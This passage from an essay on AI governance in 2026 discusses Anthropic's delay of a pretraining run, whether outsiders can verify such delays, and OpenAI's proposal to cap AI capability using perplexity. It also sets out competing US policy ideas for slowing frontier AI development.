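Anthropic kept releasing models too. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. By then Anthropic had decided to delay its next pretraining run. A developer can delay training a new model and still compete with the ones it already has, at least for a few months.

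Amodei accepts that the race will continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. American officials also use China as an argument against a moratorium.

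The first reason would be much weaker if China signed and kept a treaty, but the other two would still apply. The blogger thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and presumes that he wouldn't. Amodei's answer matters because much of the debate treats rivalry as the obstacle, and some developers may not want a long pause even if all their rivals agree to one.

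Amodei hopes that other companies will copy good practices to attract staff and customers, which he calls a "race to the top". OpenAI gave this idea some support when it matched Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But a company gives up less by letting in evaluators than by matching a rival's delay, and Google's releases suggest that example alone may not slow everyone down.

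### What held the companies' attention

Amodei gave two reasons in September for wanting to slow down. One was the incidents. The other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at helping to build the next generation. This second reason lends some support to the idea that people notice when the inputs to AI improve, because a trend that most voters couldn't see helped to change the mind of the head of a leading developer.

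But his company was still training new models, and he could see what each one added. During a long treaty, the heads of AI companies would see fewer new results. They might still hear about better algorithms, though a limit on research would reduce that too.

OpenAI's senior staff also stayed interested in pacing AI development for nearly three months, which is encouraging but well short of the years a treaty would need. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman agreed in September that the frontier needed pacing and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. In October he took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. OpenAI's statement followed at the end of November.

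During those months, new models kept arriving, further incidents came to light, Anthropic sold shares to the public, and the United States held midterm elections in which many voters turned against AI and data centres, as Johnson describes. Any of these could have kept executives interested. Their influence cannot be separated from that of a growing overhang, and delays this short would have created only a tiny overhang anyway.

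The slowdowns also don't test whether suspicion of a secret project would keep governments alert, because the companies could see many of each other's results when new models came out, and nobody had promised to stop. They could see less of how carefully their competitors worked. OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards, which is a milder version of the worry states would have under a treaty. It responded by asking for common standards, but it had already accepted the disadvantages of one pause without any assurance that others would follow.

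### Can outsiders check a delay?

Tech Trenches mainly objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic set both dates and will also decide when its safety work is good enough. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic gave something up by delaying or the original schedule was never realistic.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post similarly suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be about to use its time and compute on post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader noticed that the delay would end at about the time the new Congress arrived, and feared it was a trick.

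Others gave reasons to believe Amodei. One pointed to the transfer of researchers, which is a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic than an announcement. Another thought that someone inside the company would expose a fake, and a third that Anthropic would lose trust for very little gain. These are reasonable arguments that Amodei's account wasn't entirely made up. They are weaker against the possibility that Anthropic might have changed a plan for several reasons and later described the change as a safety measure, since employees could honestly disagree about whether it was one.

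Tech Trenches provides some stronger evidence against its own most suspicious reading. Anthropic had already told investors, in a prospectus filed on 26 October, that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the blogger believes that Anthropic did delay something. The disclosure also shows that the company made the decision well before announcing it, though outsiders still can't check the exact dates.

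Amodei's longer-term answer is to put outside evaluators inside AI companies, with roughly the access employees have. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place in some banks. Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture. In principle, such evaluators could look at internal schedules, see when a training run starts and check whether staff have actually changed jobs. METR's estimate of the speed of progress shows that outsiders can learn things from a company's records that they couldn't from its products.

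How much the evaluators can learn depends on the access they get. Thezvi argues that companies aren't giving them the full access they promised, because even a company with good intentions has trade secrets to protect. The evaluators also work by agreement with the companies they evaluate. A government that relied on them to enforce a national pause would probably want legal powers as well, and a foreign government would want its own inspectors.

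The 14-day rule is harder to verify than the delay. An evaluator could confirm fairly easily that a large training run hadn't started, but checking that researchers used a new model only for safety work would mean deciding what counts as safety work. Better ways to monitor a model's training, for example, might also help engineers train a more capable one. Tech Trenches points out that, for now, Anthropic itself decides what counts.

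### Proposals for common limits

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers share measures of AI progress and of how well people can monitor AI systems, and use them to decide when to go further. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman built on this in their statement, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which developers could relax as safety techniques and human abilities improved. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

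To set these limits, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model reads N words and gives probability pᵢ to the i-th word before seeing it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

In practice, developers count tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest thing it has to a measure of a model's IQ and has promised to publish its own progress.

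A limit on perplexity for a fixed set of texts has one clear advantage over a cap on training compute. Unlike the cap, it wouldn't have to be repeatedly tightened as algorithms improve.

It would miss other kinds of progress, though. Pachocki admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in ability. OpenAI also calculates its figures on internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

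Capability limits would not slow the overhang either, or prevent a crowd of developers from gathering at the limit, which is Ord's worry. Requiring developers to show good safeguards before moving on would at least give each of them a reason to prepare, but also a reason to choose safeguards that are easy to demonstrate.

According to Diario TI, Altman and Brockman also leave open where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, and what would happen if one didn't. They rely on agreement between companies and give governments no specific role. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks Altman for worrying about a pace he could do something about. OpenAI replies that a developer that slows down alone can't know whether others are doing the same, and that common standards would keep careful developers from falling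 behind.

Amodei wants a law requiring companies to assess risks when they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the danger was too great. Johnson reports that Amodei considered slowing the frontier either by limiting the compute that companies use for AI research or by stopping companies at a capability threshold until their safety and security had improved. Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it rewards companies for building safer technology.

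Lifland disagrees. He thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models, but he doubts that officials could avoid contested judgements about which ones are dangerous, given the state of the science. He favours caps on research compute. Inspectors could measure computing power more easily than they could judge whether a safety argument was sound, but a cap would give companies less of a direct reason to produce good ones.

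Their larger disagreement is about time. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland reads his essay as implying that a slowdown within the United States might be enough. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China would allow. He thinks the US should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have the US resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.
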